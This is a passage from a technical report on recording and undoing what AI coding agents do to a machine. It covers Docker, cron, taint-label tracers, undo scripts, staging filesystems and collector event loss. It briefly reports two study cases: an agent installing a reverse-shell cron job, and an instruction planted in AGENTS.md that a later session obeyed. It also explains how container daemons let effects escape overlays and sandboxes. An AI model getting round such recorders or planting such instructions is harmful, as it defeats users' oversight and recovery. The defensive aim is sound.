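 "Cmd": ["sh", "-c", "echo built > /work/out.txt"],
 "HostConfig": {"Binds": ["/home/ana/project:/work"], "AutoRemove": true}}
```

Here the request repeats the command line. With Docker Compose, which reads container settings from a file, the request may be the only part of the trace that lists the attached directories. The request still doesn't show what the container did. If the container ran `make`, the request would be the same whether `make` wrote one file or deleted the project.

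### Why the write can miss the agent's overlay

According to Docker's *Bind mounts*, the daemon mounts directories from its own host, not the client's. The request contains only the text of a path, which the daemon looks up in its own mount namespace. If the agent's overlay exists only in a private namespace, as with `try`, the daemon finds the original directory at that path. The container then writes `out.txt` into the real project, and discarding the overlay doesn't remove it.

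The container also reads the original files. After effect 1, the agent's `app.conf` contains `debug=true`, but a test inside the container would still find `debug=false`. If the agent creates a directory in the overlay and attaches it with `-v`, the daemon may not find it on the host. According to Docker, `-v` then creates the missing directory on the host, so the container gets an empty directory. An overlay mounted in the host's own namespace, such as `/mnt/project` in the earlier example, normally avoids these problems because the daemon can see it too.

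`docker inspect` lists a container's attached directories and whether the container can write to them. In effect 7, however, `--rm` makes the daemon delete the container when it exits, so the recorder has to run `docker inspect` before then or keep the original request.

### Effect 8, an hour later

On Debian and Ubuntu, `crontab` writes the new schedule to a temporary file and renames it to `/var/spool/cron/crontabs/ana`. The cron daemon looks for changed schedules every minute. A recorder covering the whole machine could log this sequence:

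```
09:14:14  crontab (4431)  renames a file to /var/spool/cron/crontabs/ana
09:15:01  cron (655)      reads /var/spool/cron/crontabs/ana
10:14:01  cron (655)      starts sh (9120) as user ana
10:14:01  sh (9120)       opens /home/ana/notes.txt for appending
```

By 10:14, the script has long finished and the user may have closed the harness, along with any recorder it started. The entry specifies only an hour and a minute, so cron runs it every day. If the user restores `notes.txt` but doesn't remove the entry, the file changes again the next morning. Saving the output of `crontab -l`, `atq` and `systemctl --user list-timers --all` before and after each session lets the user find newly scheduled work that hasn't happened yet.

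### Other services that act for an agent

| Service | How a command reaches it | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Container engine | Docker's socket | `docker events`, `docker inspect` |
| systemd user service | `systemctl --user`, `systemd-run --user` | `journalctl --user`, unit files in `~/.config/systemd/user` |
| cron and `at` | Job files | The system log, the job files themselves |
| launchd on macOS | `launchctl`, `open` | `~/Library/LaunchAgents`, `log show` |
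| Gradle and Bazel servers | A local network connection | Gradle: `~/.gradle/daemon`; Bazel: `command.log` in its output directory |
| Terminal multiplexer, such as tmux | A socket in `/tmp` | `tmux capture-pane`, or `pipe-pane` if already on |
| Local database, such as PostgreSQL | A socket or local port | The statement log, off by default |
| Package daemon, such as snapd | A socket | `snap changes` |

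Build servers can lead a recorder to link a change to the wrong source rather than to none. The first Gradle build in a session may start a server that stays running for hours to speed up later builds. If the user started the server from a terminal, the agent's later builds run in the user's process tree. If the agent started it, the user's later builds appear to belong to the agent.

A database's files show little about what an agent did to the data. If an agent deletes a table's rows, a snapshot shows that a few binary files in the server's data directory changed, but not which command changed them.

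### Moving the services inside the recorded boundary

One remedy is to run the agent and the services it uses in the same virtual machine and record everything there. The recorder then doesn't need to trace each process back to the agent through its parent processes, because all activity in the machine comes from the agent or its services.

Docker's agent sandboxes work this way. Each local sandbox is a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, and includes its own Docker Engine. Docker states that this engine has no connection to the host's daemon. The container in effect 7 would therefore run in the agent's virtual machine, under the same kernel, so an eBPF recorder or a snapshot of the virtual disk could capture changes made by both.

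How much stays inside the sandbox depends on how it handles the project directory. By default, the sandbox attaches the user's real files, and Docker's *Isolation layers* states that this leaves no boundary between the agent's edits and the host. If the agent changes a build script and the user later runs it on the host, the effects of that run occur outside the recorded machine. In clone mode, the agent works on a private copy, and its edits reach the host only when the user fetches them. Docker's *Architecture* notes that the default mode keeps the project's absolute path, so a file has the same path in logs from the sandbox and the host.

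Some services remain shared between the sandbox and the host. For example, if the host runs an SSH agent, the program that holds a user's SSH keys, the sandbox can forward requests to it. The keys stay on the host, but a command in the sandbox can still have the agent use them to sign a login.

A sandbox that covers only shell commands and their child processes leaves daemons outside. Docker commands need an exemption from Claude Code's shell sandbox, and according to Anthropic, Claude Code matches that exemption against the text of the whole tool call. The pattern `docker *` therefore wouldn't match `bash setup.sh`, and effect 7 would probably fail. Giving the sandbox access to Docker's socket would let the script run, but it would also effectively give the agent access to the host. On Linux, blocking Unix sockets requires an optional seccomp filter, and without it the sandbox may not cut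 commands off from local daemons. As an alternative, Anthropic suggests running the whole Claude Code process in a container or virtual machine.

A virtual machine doesn't identify which tool call caused an effect, and the effects of two agents in one machine would be as hard to separate as those of two agents on a laptop. Recording effect 8 also requires the machine and its recorder to be running at 10:14. If the user has deleted the sandbox by then, the job never runs.

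### Joining the daemon's log to the tool call

Another remedy leaves the daemons where they are and uses their own logs. For effect 7, `docker events` could print these lines, shortened here:

```
09:14:13.702 container create 5e1f... (image=alpine, name=calm_river)
09:14:13.981 container start 5e1f... (image=alpine, name=calm_river)
09:14:14.012 container die 5e1f... (exitCode=0, image=alpine, name=calm_river)
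09:14:14.053 container destroy 5e1f... (image=alpine, name=calm_river)
```

The lines don't identify the client that requested the container. Matching them to process 4402 by time can fail if the user starts another `alpine` container at the same moment. Docker also returns only the last 256 past events, so the recorder should start the command before the session and save its output as it arrives.

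Matching by request is more reliable. The harness can give each tool call its own socket and a relay that logs whatever passes through it:

```bash
socat -v UNIX-LISTEN:/var/tmp/call17.sock,fork \
  UNIX-CONNECT:/var/run/docker.sock 2> /var/tmp/call17.log &
DOCKER_HOST=unix:///var/tmp/call17.sock bash setup.sh
```

The log for call 17 then contains the request and the daemon's reply with the container's ID. The container's cgroup normally has the same ID in its name, so an eBPF recorder covering the whole machine can identify the container's processes. When one of them opens `/work/out.txt`, the recorder uses the `Binds` entry to translate the path to `/home/ana/project/out.txt`. A program that connects to `/var/run/docker.sock` directly bypasses the relay, but its container still appears in `docker events` and can be detected because it has no matching request in the log.

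Other services need their own methods. Cron's log line for effect 8 contains the command it ran, `date >> /home/ana/notes.txt`, which the recorder can match to the entry that `crontab` saved. An `at` job keeps most of the environment variables of the shell that created it, so a variable containing the call number is still set when the job runs. Many PostgreSQL clients send the value of `PGAPPNAME` to the server, which can include it in the statement log. These methods can't cover a daemon whose log omits the request.

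### Labels that travel with files and sockets

A kernel recorder can label the agent's processes and pass the label to any process that reads a file they wrote. This works across unrelated processes and requires no special handling for cron or any other service.

Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, describe a tracer that assigns a new label to each independent prompt the agent sends to its model. Like AgentSight, it reads the model traffic through eBPF programs attached to the TLS library. It then applies these rules:

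| Operation | What happens to the label |
|---|---|
| A process starts a child | The child inherits it |
| A process writes to a file | The file's inode receives it |
| A process opens or executes the file | The process receives it |
| A process connects or sends data over a socket | The socket receives it |
| Another process receives the data with `recvmsg` | That process receives it |

In effect 8, the label would pass from `crontab` to the schedule file, then to the cron daemon, and an hour later to `sh` and `notes.txt`. But the rules, taken literally, would also pass the label from the cron daemon to every other job that cron starts.

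AgentLoupe limits such spreading in several ways. A new prompt gets a new label even if the process already had one, and the tracer stores a link between the two labels. It blocks transfers that would replace a newer label with an older one or bring in a label from another session, but logs them as possible connections. Users can also make labels expire or exclude particular sources of noise.

In one case study, an agent installed an hourly cron job that opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets someone else run commands on the machine. AgentLoupe collected 165 log entries and traced both the later shell and its connection back to the exchange with the model that had produced the script. In the other, an agent wrote a malicious instruction into `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions for coding agents. A later session read the file and ran `echo hacked` in response to an ordinary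 request. The 126 log entries from this case linked the two sessions through the file.

Bao and colleagues argue that AgentSight would miss both links because it follows only the agent's process tree and a short time window. Their argument follows from AgentSight's published design, but they leave a direct comparison on such cases to future work. Neither case involves a request to a daemon over a local socket. It is unclear whether AgentLoupe would follow effect 7, because the Docker daemon normally receives requests with `read` and AgentLoupe's published rules mention only `recvmsg`.

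They also measured how long Claude Code took to finish three tasks, averaging five runs of each:

| Task | No recorder | AgentSight | AgentLoupe, labels not passed on | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore a repository | 167.14 s | +4.5% | +1.7% | +4.5% |
| Write code | 100.40 s | +2.5% | +3.1% | +8.0% |
| Compile | 23.00 s | +1.7% | −0.1% | +7.7% |

The overhead was at most 8.0% for AgentLoupe and 4.5% for AgentSight. Passing on the labels added about 1.8 seconds to the compile task, which gives the clearest estimate because it makes few model calls and so has less random variation. The paper doesn't report the spread between runs.

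Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how often AgentLoupe creates a false link or misses a real one. Two successful cases aren't enough to estimate either rate, particularly when the researchers already knew which link to look for.

### Agent-Warden's simpler marks

The tracer in *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) doesn't read model traffic, so it can mark a process or file as connected to the agent but can't identify the prompt responsible. A marked process passes its mark to its child processes and to any file it successfully writes. A process that successfully reads a marked file is also marked. A renamed file keeps its mark. When a marked child exits, its parent receives the mark, which keeps short-lived helpers in the history.

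The paper expresses this as an equation:

τ(t+1) = τ(t) ∨ (τ(t) ⊗ C(t))

Here τ is a row of zeros and ones with one position for each process and file, where 1 means marked. C describes the event at time *t*. If the event can pass on a mark, C is a table of zeros with a single 1, in the row of the source and the column of the destination. The ⊗ sign means matrix multiplication with "and" and "or" in place of "times" and "plus", and ∨ means "or". When cron reads the marked schedule file, the product has a 1 in cron's position, so cron becomes marked. In practice, the eBPF program only needs to update the destination's mark. The equation can turn a 0 into a 1 but never the reverse, so later events never remove a mark.

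Agent-Warden can store the marks in a table indexed by process number, which works on older kernels, but it must then delete entries when processes exit. It can instead attach the marks to the kernel's records of processes and inodes, and the kernel frees them along with those records. Marks on files disappear if the kernel drops the inode from memory or the computer restarts. For effect 8, losing the inode after 09:15 would do no harm because cron has already read the file and carries the mark itself, but a restart would break the link.

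Cui and colleagues tested a case where a script wrote and renamed a file and an independent program later read it. Both versions found the whole expected chain in all 30 runs on each of two machines. The runs repeated one prepared scenario, so they show that the rules work consistently but don't show that the links are accurate in ordinary use. In one recorded session, the delayed read came tens of seconds after the agent had finished, a much shorter gap than in effect 8.

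In a stress test of 1,000 cycles of starting processes and handling files, Agent-Warden increased the running time by 0.2% to 1.1% on an x86 machine and by 3.5% on an ARM machine. The x86 increases are smaller than the variation between runs. Agent-Warden's figures aren't comparable with AgentLoupe's, which come from whole agent tasks and include the overhead of reading the model traffic.

Agent-Warden doesn't cover Unix sockets, pipes, io_uring or memory-mapped files, so in effect 7 the mark would stop at the Docker client and `out.txt` would stay unmarked. The rule for exiting children can also mark too much. If a process's original parent has already exited, the process's mark may pass to systemd, and every service systemd starts afterwards could then inherit it.

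### How one cache file can mark unrelated work

Suppose `npm install` in effect 4 writes an index file to npm's cache. The next day, Ana installs packages in three other projects, and npm reads that file each time, so all three npm processes are marked. If each writes 200 files, one cache file has led to 600 marked files in projects the agent never opened. Ana's editor then reads one of them, and every file she saves afterwards is marked too.

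Excluding the cache would remove this noise, but it would also hide a poisoned package spreading from the agent's session to the other projects by the same route. A recorder can instead keep the links and sort them by the number of steps from the agent, so that a reviewer sees the cache file before the 600 files that npm wrote after reading it.

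## Turning recorded events into a set of changes that can be undone

To reverse a session, a user needs a change set rather than a log of thousands of events. The change set has one entry for each changed path, with a copy of what was there before and an operation that puts it back. A recorder can build the change set from the events in six steps.

### From raw events to net changes

These eleven events come from effects 1, 2 and 3 of the test script. The inode numbers on the right are the kind that Audit records or an eBPF program can read. The list leaves out some calls, such as the one that gives `sed`'s new file the old file's permissions.

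```
 1 sed     access("/etc/ld.so.preload") = -1 ENOENT
 2 sed     openat(AT_FDCWD, "./sedXq3T9a", O_CREAT|O_EXCL) = 4       new inode 262310
 3 sed     write(4) = 11
 4 sed     rename("./sedXq3T9a", "app.conf") = 0                     replaces inode 262201
 5 rm      openat(AT_FDCWD, "scratch/", O_DIRECTORY) = 3             inode 262400
 6 rm      unlinkat(3, "notes.md", 0) = 0                            inode 262401
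 7 rm      unlinkat(AT_FDCWD, "scratch/", AT_REMOVEDIR) = 0          inode 262400
 8 mktemp  openat(AT_FDCWD, "/tmp/tmp.R7kQ2mVx4L", O_CREAT|O_EXCL) = 3   new inode 57
 9 bash    openat(AT_FDCWD, "/tmp/tmp.R7kQ2mVx4L", O_WRONLY|O_TRUNC) = 3 inode 57
10 date    write(1) = 32
11 rm      unlinkat(AT_FDCWD, "/tmp/tmp.R7kQ2mVx4L", 0) = 0          inode 57
```

Step 1 drops the calls that failed. Here only event 1 failed, a search for a file that doesn't exist. Failed calls should stay in the original log, because an auditor may be interested in a refused deletion.

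| Event | Operation | Path as recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Create | `./sedXq3T9a` |
| 3 | Write | Descriptor 4 |
| 4 | Rename | `./sedXq3T9a` to `app.conf` |
| 5 | Open directory | `scratch/` |
| 6 | Delete | `notes.md`, relative to descriptor 3 |
| 7 | Remove directory | `scratch/` |
| 8 | Create | `/tmp/tmp.R7kQ2mVx4L` |
| 9 | Empty the file | `/tmp/tmp.R7kQ2mVx4L` |
| 10 | Write | Descriptor 1 |
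| 11 | Delete | `/tmp/tmp.R7kQ2mVx4L` |

Step 2 works out the full path for each event. To do this, the recorder needs the process's working directory, open descriptors and mount namespace when the event occurred. Event 5 shows that descriptor 3 is `scratch/`, so event 6 deleted `scratch/notes.md`. Before `date` starts, bash copies the descriptor from event 9 to descriptor 1, so event 10 writes to the temporary file.

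If a path contains a symbolic link, the recorder must use the link's target at the time of the event, because a later command may redirect the link. Opening a link normally opens its target, but deleting or renaming a link affects only the link. In the next table, `$P` stands for `/home/ana/project` and `$T` for the temporary file's path. Event 5 is no longer needed, so it is left out.

| Event | Operation | Full path |
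|---|---|---|
| 2 | Create | `$P/sedXq3T9a` |
| 3 | Write | `$P/sedXq3T9a` |
| 4 | Rename | `$P/sedXq3T9a` to `$P/app.conf` |
| 6 | Delete | `$P/scratch/notes.md` |
| 7 | Remove directory | `$P/scratch` |
| 8 | Create | `$T` |
| 9 | Empty the file | `$T` |
| 10 | Write | `$T` |
| 11 | Delete | `$T` |

Step 3 groups the events by device and inode, which stay the same when a file gets a new name. The write in event 3 therefore counts as part of the new `app.conf`.

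| Device, inode | Path at the start | Events | Path at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:01, 262201 | `$P/app.conf` | 4 | None |
| 08:01, 262310 | None | 2, 3, 4 | `$P/app.conf` |
| 08:01, 262401 | `$P/scratch/notes.md` | 6 | None |
| 08:01, 262400 | `$P/scratch` | 7 | None |
| 00:2a, 57 | None | 8, 9, 10, 11 | None |

A filesystem can give a deleted file's inode number to a new file, so the recorder must end an inode's history once the inode has no names or open descriptors left. A file's device or inode number can also differ between an overlay and the disk below it. According to the Linux kernel documentation, if all the layers are on one filesystem, a file in the overlay has the overlay's device number but the underlying file's inode number.

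Step 4 reduces the history to one net change per path by comparing what each path referred to at the start and at the end.

| Path | At the start | At the end | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| `$P/app.conf` | 262201 | 262310 | Modified |
| `$P/sedXq3T9a` | Nothing | Nothing | None |
| `$P/scratch` | 262400 | Nothing | Deleted |
| `$P/scratch/notes.md` | 262401 | Nothing | Deleted |
| `$T` | Nothing | Nothing | None |

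The two temporary files are dropped from the change set but should stay in the log. Folding is easier if each event includes what the path pointed to before the event. Every journal entry in YoloFS, the filesystem built by Zhong and colleagues, has a field for this. The first entry for a path gives its starting state, and replaying the entries gives its final state, so YoloFS can fold one command's events without reading the rest of the journal. Ordinary system calls don't always provide the earlier state. For example, an `openat` call with `O_CREAT` but not `O_EXCL` succeeds whether or not the file already existed, so the recorder needs a list of the files that existed before the session.

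### Where the old content comes from

Step 5 attaches a before-image to each entry. Suppose the recorder has saved the old files in `/var/tmp/before`:

| Path | Net change | Before-image |
|---|---|---|
| `$P/app.conf` | Modified | `/var/tmp/before/app.conf` |
| `$P/scratch` | Deleted | Owner, permissions and timestamps |
| `$P/scratch/notes.md` | Deleted | `/var/tmp/before/scratch/notes.md` |

The events can't supply these copies because they don't contain the old content. *CoAgent* (2026), which describes a system for coordinating several agents, gives deleting a database as an example of a change that nobody can reverse without preparation. The system's tools therefore have one part that saves what is needed to reverse the change, one that makes the change and one that reverses it. A shell command is harder to prepare for because the recorder usually has no advance list of the files the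 command will change.

The copy can come from three places:

| Source | Version of the file | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | As of the snapshot | May predate the user's latest edits |
| Untouched lower layer of an overlay | As of the agent's first write, if nobody edits the original | Covers only commands inside the overlay |
| Copy made at the moment of writing | Just before the agent's first write | The command has to wait for the copy |

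For example, if Ana adds a line to `app.conf` after the snapshot and the agent edits the file an hour later, restoring the snapshot's version also removes her line. Taking a snapshot before every tool call leaves less time for this to happen.

Copying a file just before it changes avoids the problem but requires a mechanism that can pause the operation, such as ptrace, an Endpoint Security authorisation request or the recorder's own filesystem. inotify reports the change too late. The recorder has to make the copy when a program opens the file, because opening it with `O_TRUNC` empties it before the program writes anything.

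### Writing the undo

Step 6 writes the inverse operations, starting with the last change:

```bash
cd /home/ana/project
mkdir scratch                                      # reverses event 7
cp -a /var/tmp/before/scratch/notes.md scratch/    # reverses event 6
cp -a /var/tmp/before/app.conf app.conf.undo
mv app.conf.undo app.conf                          # reverses event 4
```

The order of the undo steps matters because `notes.md` can't be restored until its directory exists. The directory's own permissions and timestamps should be restored last, since adding a file changes the directory's timestamp and a file can't be added to a read-only directory. If the agent swapped the names of two files, moving either one straight back would overwrite the other. YoloFS has the same problem when it applies staged renames, and solves it by moving the files to temporary names first.

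An effect on another computer, such as the upload in effect 6, gets an entry in the change set without an automatic inverse.

### Edits made after the agent's

Restoring a before-image also removes anything that someone has since added to the file. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, compared three ways to undo an agent's edit on four versions of a small text file:

| Situation | Always restore the old file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
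|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Restored | Restored | Restored |
| Later edit to another paragraph | Later edit lost | Undo stopped, later edit kept | Agent's edit removed, later edit kept |
| Later edit to the same line | Later edit lost | Undo stopped, later edit kept | Undo stopped, later edit kept |

All four versions gave the same results. *EvoUndo* (2026) reports a similar test on the stored state of agent harnesses, in which restoring a full snapshot lost a later valid change in all 300 tasks.

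To restore a file only if it is unchanged, the recorder can save a hash of the agent's version right after the tool call:

```bash
f=/home/ana/project/app.conf
sha256sum < "$f" > /var/tmp/app.conf.after

# later, when the user asks for an undo:
if [ "$(sha256sum < "$f")" = "$(cat /var/tmp/app.conf.after)" ]; then
  cp -a /var/tmp/before/app.conf "$f.undo" && mv "$f.undo" "$f"
else
  echo "$f has changed since the agent's edit" >&2
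fi
```

If the recorder waited until the end of the session to compute the hash, the hash could include an edit by the user, and the undo would then pass the check and overwrite that edit. The undo should make the same comparison before deleting a file that the agent created. It should also check that nothing else is at a deleted file's path before restoring the file. The hash covers only content, so the undo should compare the file's owner and permissions too.

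A save made between the check and the `mv` is still lost. Waghmare and Sufi made their later edits one at a time, so their tests don't cover this race. Recent versions of GNU `mv` have an `--exchange` option that swaps two files in one step. An undo could swap first, hash the file it has just swapped out, and swap back if the hash is wrong.

When the check fails, a merge may still work, but it needs a full copy of the agent's version instead of just a hash:

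```bash
git merge-file -p app.conf /var/tmp/after/app.conf /var/tmp/before/app.conf
```

Git finds the differences between the agent's version and the old one and applies them to the current file. The `-p` option prints the result for review instead of changing the file. A merge without conflicts can still break a program, for example if Ana's new code calls a function that the undo removes.

Security researchers worked on this problem long before coding agents existed. *Suspicious-Taint-Based Access Control for Protecting OS from Network Attacks* (2016) describes Taser, a 2005 tool that used the system's audit log to identify the files an attack had affected, so that administrators could restore only those. *Ancora* (2025), which deals with attacks on web applications, rewinds the affected files and then replays the legitimate operations, because restoring the whole system would lose legitimate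 users' data. Replaying an agent session this way would require a record of the user's edits as well as the agent's.

### Staging changes or writing in place

Researchers disagree about whether an agent's changes should reach the real files before the user approves them. An ordinary overlay stages changes in a separate place. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) proposes an inverse overlay for a shell that takes instructions in natural language. It lets commands change the real files immediately and moves the old versions into a separate layer.

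They object that other programs see changes only after a delay, that accumulated layers cause a slowdown, and that an overlay can't be undone once it is committed. Changes to special files, such as those in `/proc`, also have no effect in an overlay.

With an inverse overlay, the user can continue working and undo an operation much later, when they notice a mistake. Programs read the real files directly, so a long history takes up disk space but doesn't slow them down. The user can also undo one operation, or just its changes to a single file, without undoing later operations. To detect conflicts, NaSh would store an identifier and a version number for each file and compare them before restoring anything.

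That comparison can't detect every conflict. In an example from the paper, one operation installs a package and a later one installs a second package that depends on it. Undoing only the first leaves the package manager in an inconsistent state, even if the two operations changed none of the same files.

Writing in place also exposes other programs to the agent's mistakes. If the agent empties a config file, a running server may reload it, or a file-sync service may copy it to other machines, before anyone can react. The inverse overlay must also have the old version safely on disk before the change begins, so if the disk fills up, it has to block the command or give up the ability to undo it. Staging fails more safely, because the originals remain even if the recorder crashes. NaSh is a design without measurements, so we don't know how much the copying would slow down ordinary commands.

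The two approaches can be combined. A staging tool could save before-images as it applies approved changes, so the user could still undo them after committing. The changes would still be invisible to the user's editor and test server until they were applied.

### YoloFS, a working staging system

YoloFS covers the whole filesystem, so it can stage effects 4 and 5 as well as changes to the project. The container in effect 7 can bypass `try`, and would probably bypass YoloFS too.

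YoloFS keeps staged files in one flat directory. An in-memory table maps each changed path to a staged file, an original file or nothing. Renaming a file changes only the table, whereas OverlayFS first copies the file's contents. After each command, YoloFS adds a marker to its journal and shows the agent which files the command created, changed, renamed or deleted. The agent can return to an earlier marker, but the abandoned changes stay in the journal for the user to inspect. Only the user can apply the changes to the real files. YoloFS can also prompt the user before a program reads a sensitive file, because undoing file changes cannot reverse a leak.

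Claude Code reversed the damage in eight of the 11 tasks with hidden side effects, including two of the three that ran a compiled program without source code. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a deleted file was easy to notice. A list of changes from a large package install would be much harder to check.

Zhong and colleagues also ran 112 routine tasks. Claude Code completed 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it, and the average number of permission requests fell from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. Each task was a single operation such as copying or deleting a file, so the results show that YoloFS doesn't interfere with simple work but reveal little about long sessions. Nobody else edited the files during the tests.

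YoloFS's speed was within 2% of ext4's when reading and writing a 1 GB staged file. In a Linux kernel development workload, the only notable extra time was 3.5 seconds to apply more than 100,000 files at the end. OverlayFS was 18% slower than YoloFS on the same workload. In a separate test, OverlayFS failed after about 50 snapshots because the list of layers became too long for the mount options.

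### Rolling back when a command fails

*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) treats each command like a database transaction. A filter classifies commands as safe, unsafe or uncertain based on their text. The sandbox runs safe commands normally, blocks unsafe ones, and copies the whole workspace before running uncertain ones such as `pip install`. If an uncertain command returns a non-zero exit code, the sandbox restores the copy. Otherwise, it deletes the copy.

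Yan tested ten scenarios in 80 attempts, divided equally among safe commands, blocked commands, failures that needed a rollback and valid changes. All 80 had the intended result. Copying a 250 MB workspace increased the time for `pip install` from 4.69 to 6.51 seconds. The paper reports this as a 14.5% overhead, but the extra 1.82 seconds is about 39% of 4.69.

Copying and restoring worked in the tests, but the exit code is a poor sign of whether a command did harm. A successful `rm -r scratch/` returns zero, so unless the filter blocked it, the sandbox would then immediately delete its only copy of the directory. The hidden side effects in the YoloFS tests would also usually come from commands that succeed. A test suite, though, returns a non-zero code when it finds a bug, and a rollback would then delete the reports that explain the failure. Keeping the copy until the user has reviewed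 the session would fix both problems but use more disk space.

### Hard links, metadata, open files and databases

Suppose `app.conf` and `defaults.conf` are hard links to the same file. Running `sed -i` on `app.conf` gives it a new inode, so `defaults.conf` keeps the old content. Copying the old text back to `app.conf` leaves two separate files, so a later edit to one no longer changes the other. Running `ln -f defaults.conf app.conf` restores both the text and the link. If a program instead wrote to the shared inode, the undo should write the old content into the existing file, which restores it under both names.

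An overlay normally breaks such links itself. Goldstein's *ovl*, a change to the kernel's documentation, says that one purpose of OverlayFS's optional inode index is to prevent this. A recorder that archives layers should be careful with the index, because a copied layer won't mount with indexing enabled until someone removes the stored index and an extended attribute.

The undo should restore a file's content first, then its owner, permissions, extended attributes and finally timestamps. This order matters because writing to a file or changing its owner can clear special permission bits and capabilities, which are privileges stored in an extended attribute. Restoring another user's ownership requires root.

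Tools built for agents often restore less than this. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen et al., 2026) saves the workspace in a separate Git repository at every model call and tool call, so that an agent can return to an earlier step. GPT-5.4 completed 87.8% of 82 long engineering tasks with this ability and 62.2% without it. It completed 78.0% when it instead started again from the beginning with notes from earlier attempts. But AgentRewind doesn't restore empty directories or any permission bit except the executable one. If the workspace itself is a Git repository, rewinding restores the files but leaves the agent's commits in the history.

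Running programs can also keep the changed files open. If the agent starts a server that writes to `server.log` and the undo replaces that file, the server continues writing to the old inode, which no longer has a name. `lsof +L1` lists open files in this state, and restarting the program makes it use the restored file. A deleted file that has no before-image can sometimes be recovered because a program still has it open. If process 4500 has the file open as descriptor 3, `cp /proc/4500/fd/3 recovered` saves its contents. DeltaBox, by Dong and colleagues, also allows for open files by keeping an old set of layers until nothing refers to it.

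SQLite's *Documentation Source Text* warns that a copy of a database made during a transaction may mix old and new content. It recommends the library's backup function, which the command `sqlite3 app.db ".backup before.db"` uses. After a failed transaction, a plain copy must include the accompanying `-journal` or `-wal` file. The documentation also lists pairing a database with the wrong journal as a cause of corruption. The change set should therefore treat these files as one entry, and the undo should restore them together while no program is using the database.

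Restoring the whole database also erases rows added later, and a hash check can only block the undo. Waghmare and Sufi instead saved the values that an agent's update replaced, and reversed the update only in rows that still held the agent's value. This preserved later edits to other rows. If someone had since changed the same row, the reversal matched nothing and left that row as it was.

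## Comparing coverage, event loss and overhead, and choosing a combination

A change set can reverse only what a recorder has captured, and every recording mechanism misses something. The table compares the mechanisms on the eight effects of the test script. "Yes" means the record contains both the effect and the process that carried it out. "No author" means the record contains the effect but not the process.

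| Mechanism | 1: config file | 2: deleted directory | 3: temporary file | 4: package | 5: startup file | 6: upload | 7: container | 8: later write |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlay | No author | No author | Missed | No author | No author | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Snapshots | No author | No author | Missed | No author | No author | Missed | No author | No author |
| inotify | No author | No author | No author | No author | No author | Missed | No author | No author |
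| fanotify, as root | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Missed | Yes | Yes |
| strace | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Missed | Missed |
| Linux Audit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| eBPF, agent's cgroup only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Missed | Missed |
| eBPF, whole machine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Endpoint Security | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Missed | No author | Yes |
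| ETW | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No author | Yes |
| Network proxy | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | No author | Missed | Missed |

These entries are based on each mechanism's documented behaviour, not on measurements. They apply to a recorder that covers the project, the home directory, `/tmp` and the system directories, has all the rules it needs, runs until the cron job has finished, and loses no events. The macOS and Windows rows are for equivalent commands, with Docker in a virtual machine that shares the project folder.

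Overlays and snapshots are the only methods in the table that keep the old files. A "yes" for effect 7 or 8 means the record identifies the container's or cron's process, but linking that process to the agent may still require the daemon's logs or labels. A "yes" for effect 6 means the record includes the connection but not the data.

The table leaves out recorders that poll the list of running processes. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) describes one that works on Linux, macOS and Windows and combines polling with file notifications. It can miss any process that starts and ends between two polls. With a poll every 50 ms, the chance of catching a 5 ms `sed` process is roughly one in ten. Polling also made three fixed workloads on Linux take between 62% and 409% longer at the median.

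### Events lost under heavy load

The August 2026 study of kernel telemetry by Houssel and colleagues shows how far real collectors can fall short of the table. They gave each collector its own Fedora 35 virtual machine, kept its default settings, and ran network, file and process workloads with and without it. Each workload contained a type of event whose number they knew in advance, such as 50,000 process creations. They calculated the loss as:

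loss = (1 − events traced ÷ events expected) × 100%

If a collector logged 4,500 of the 50,000 process creations, for example, its loss would be 91%. The open-source collectors in the main test were research systems, most of which build a graph linking processes to files and connections:

| Collector | Source of events | Overhead | Events lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| eAudit | eBPF, 81 system calls | 5.9% on network, 12% on file work | None |
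| SPADE | auditd | 13.4% on process work | 91–99% |
| CamFlow | Patched kernel | 55% on network, 45% on file work | 95–96% in two workloads, none on process work |
| ConProv | eBPF, nine kernel interfaces | Not comparable because it records so little | More than 97% |

ProvBPF, which also builds graphs, lost most of its events too. eAudit avoids the work of building a graph by writing a plain stream of system calls. In a separate study, Houssel and colleagues tested general-purpose collectors and found considerable event loss when a tool monitored many system calls.

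A second experiment measured the cost of recording one container while an identical one ran beside it. Using eBPF programs on LSM hooks, they compared three places to discard the second container's events:

| Where filtering happens | Network | Files | Processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the program runs, by attaching it to the cgroup | 0.69% | 7.89% | 0.45% |
| Inside the program | 0.85% | 8.55% | 0.85% |
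| After the program has sent the events | 1.65% | 9.55% | 1.66% |

Attaching an LSM program to the cgroup added the least overhead in all three workloads. These small programs recorded far less than a complete collector would, so the percentages show the relative overhead of filtering rather than the overhead a user should expect from a product.

### eAudit's own measurements

*eAudit* (Sekar, Kimm and Aich, 2024) measured event loss with two simple benchmarks, chosen because their system calls were predictable. One imitates the file activity of a mail server, and the other repeatedly starts `/bin/echo`. On the file benchmark, CamFlow lost about 66% of events, ProvBPF about 98%, Sysdig about 60%, and Tetragon and Tracee about 90%. On workloads that used many processor cores, Sysdig lost more than 95% of events in the worst case.

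eAudit lost nothing, even at about 17 million system calls per second on 12 cores. Its developers ran these tests, but Houssel and colleagues' independent result of zero loss supports them.

Most of eAudit's advantage comes from handling events in batches. On the 12-core machine, adding a message to the shared buffer took about 0.8 microseconds and waking the reader took about 2.9. Doing both for every event would cost 3.7 microseconds, which limits the collector to about 270,000 events per second. eAudit instead puts 100 events in each message and wakes the reader once every eight messages:

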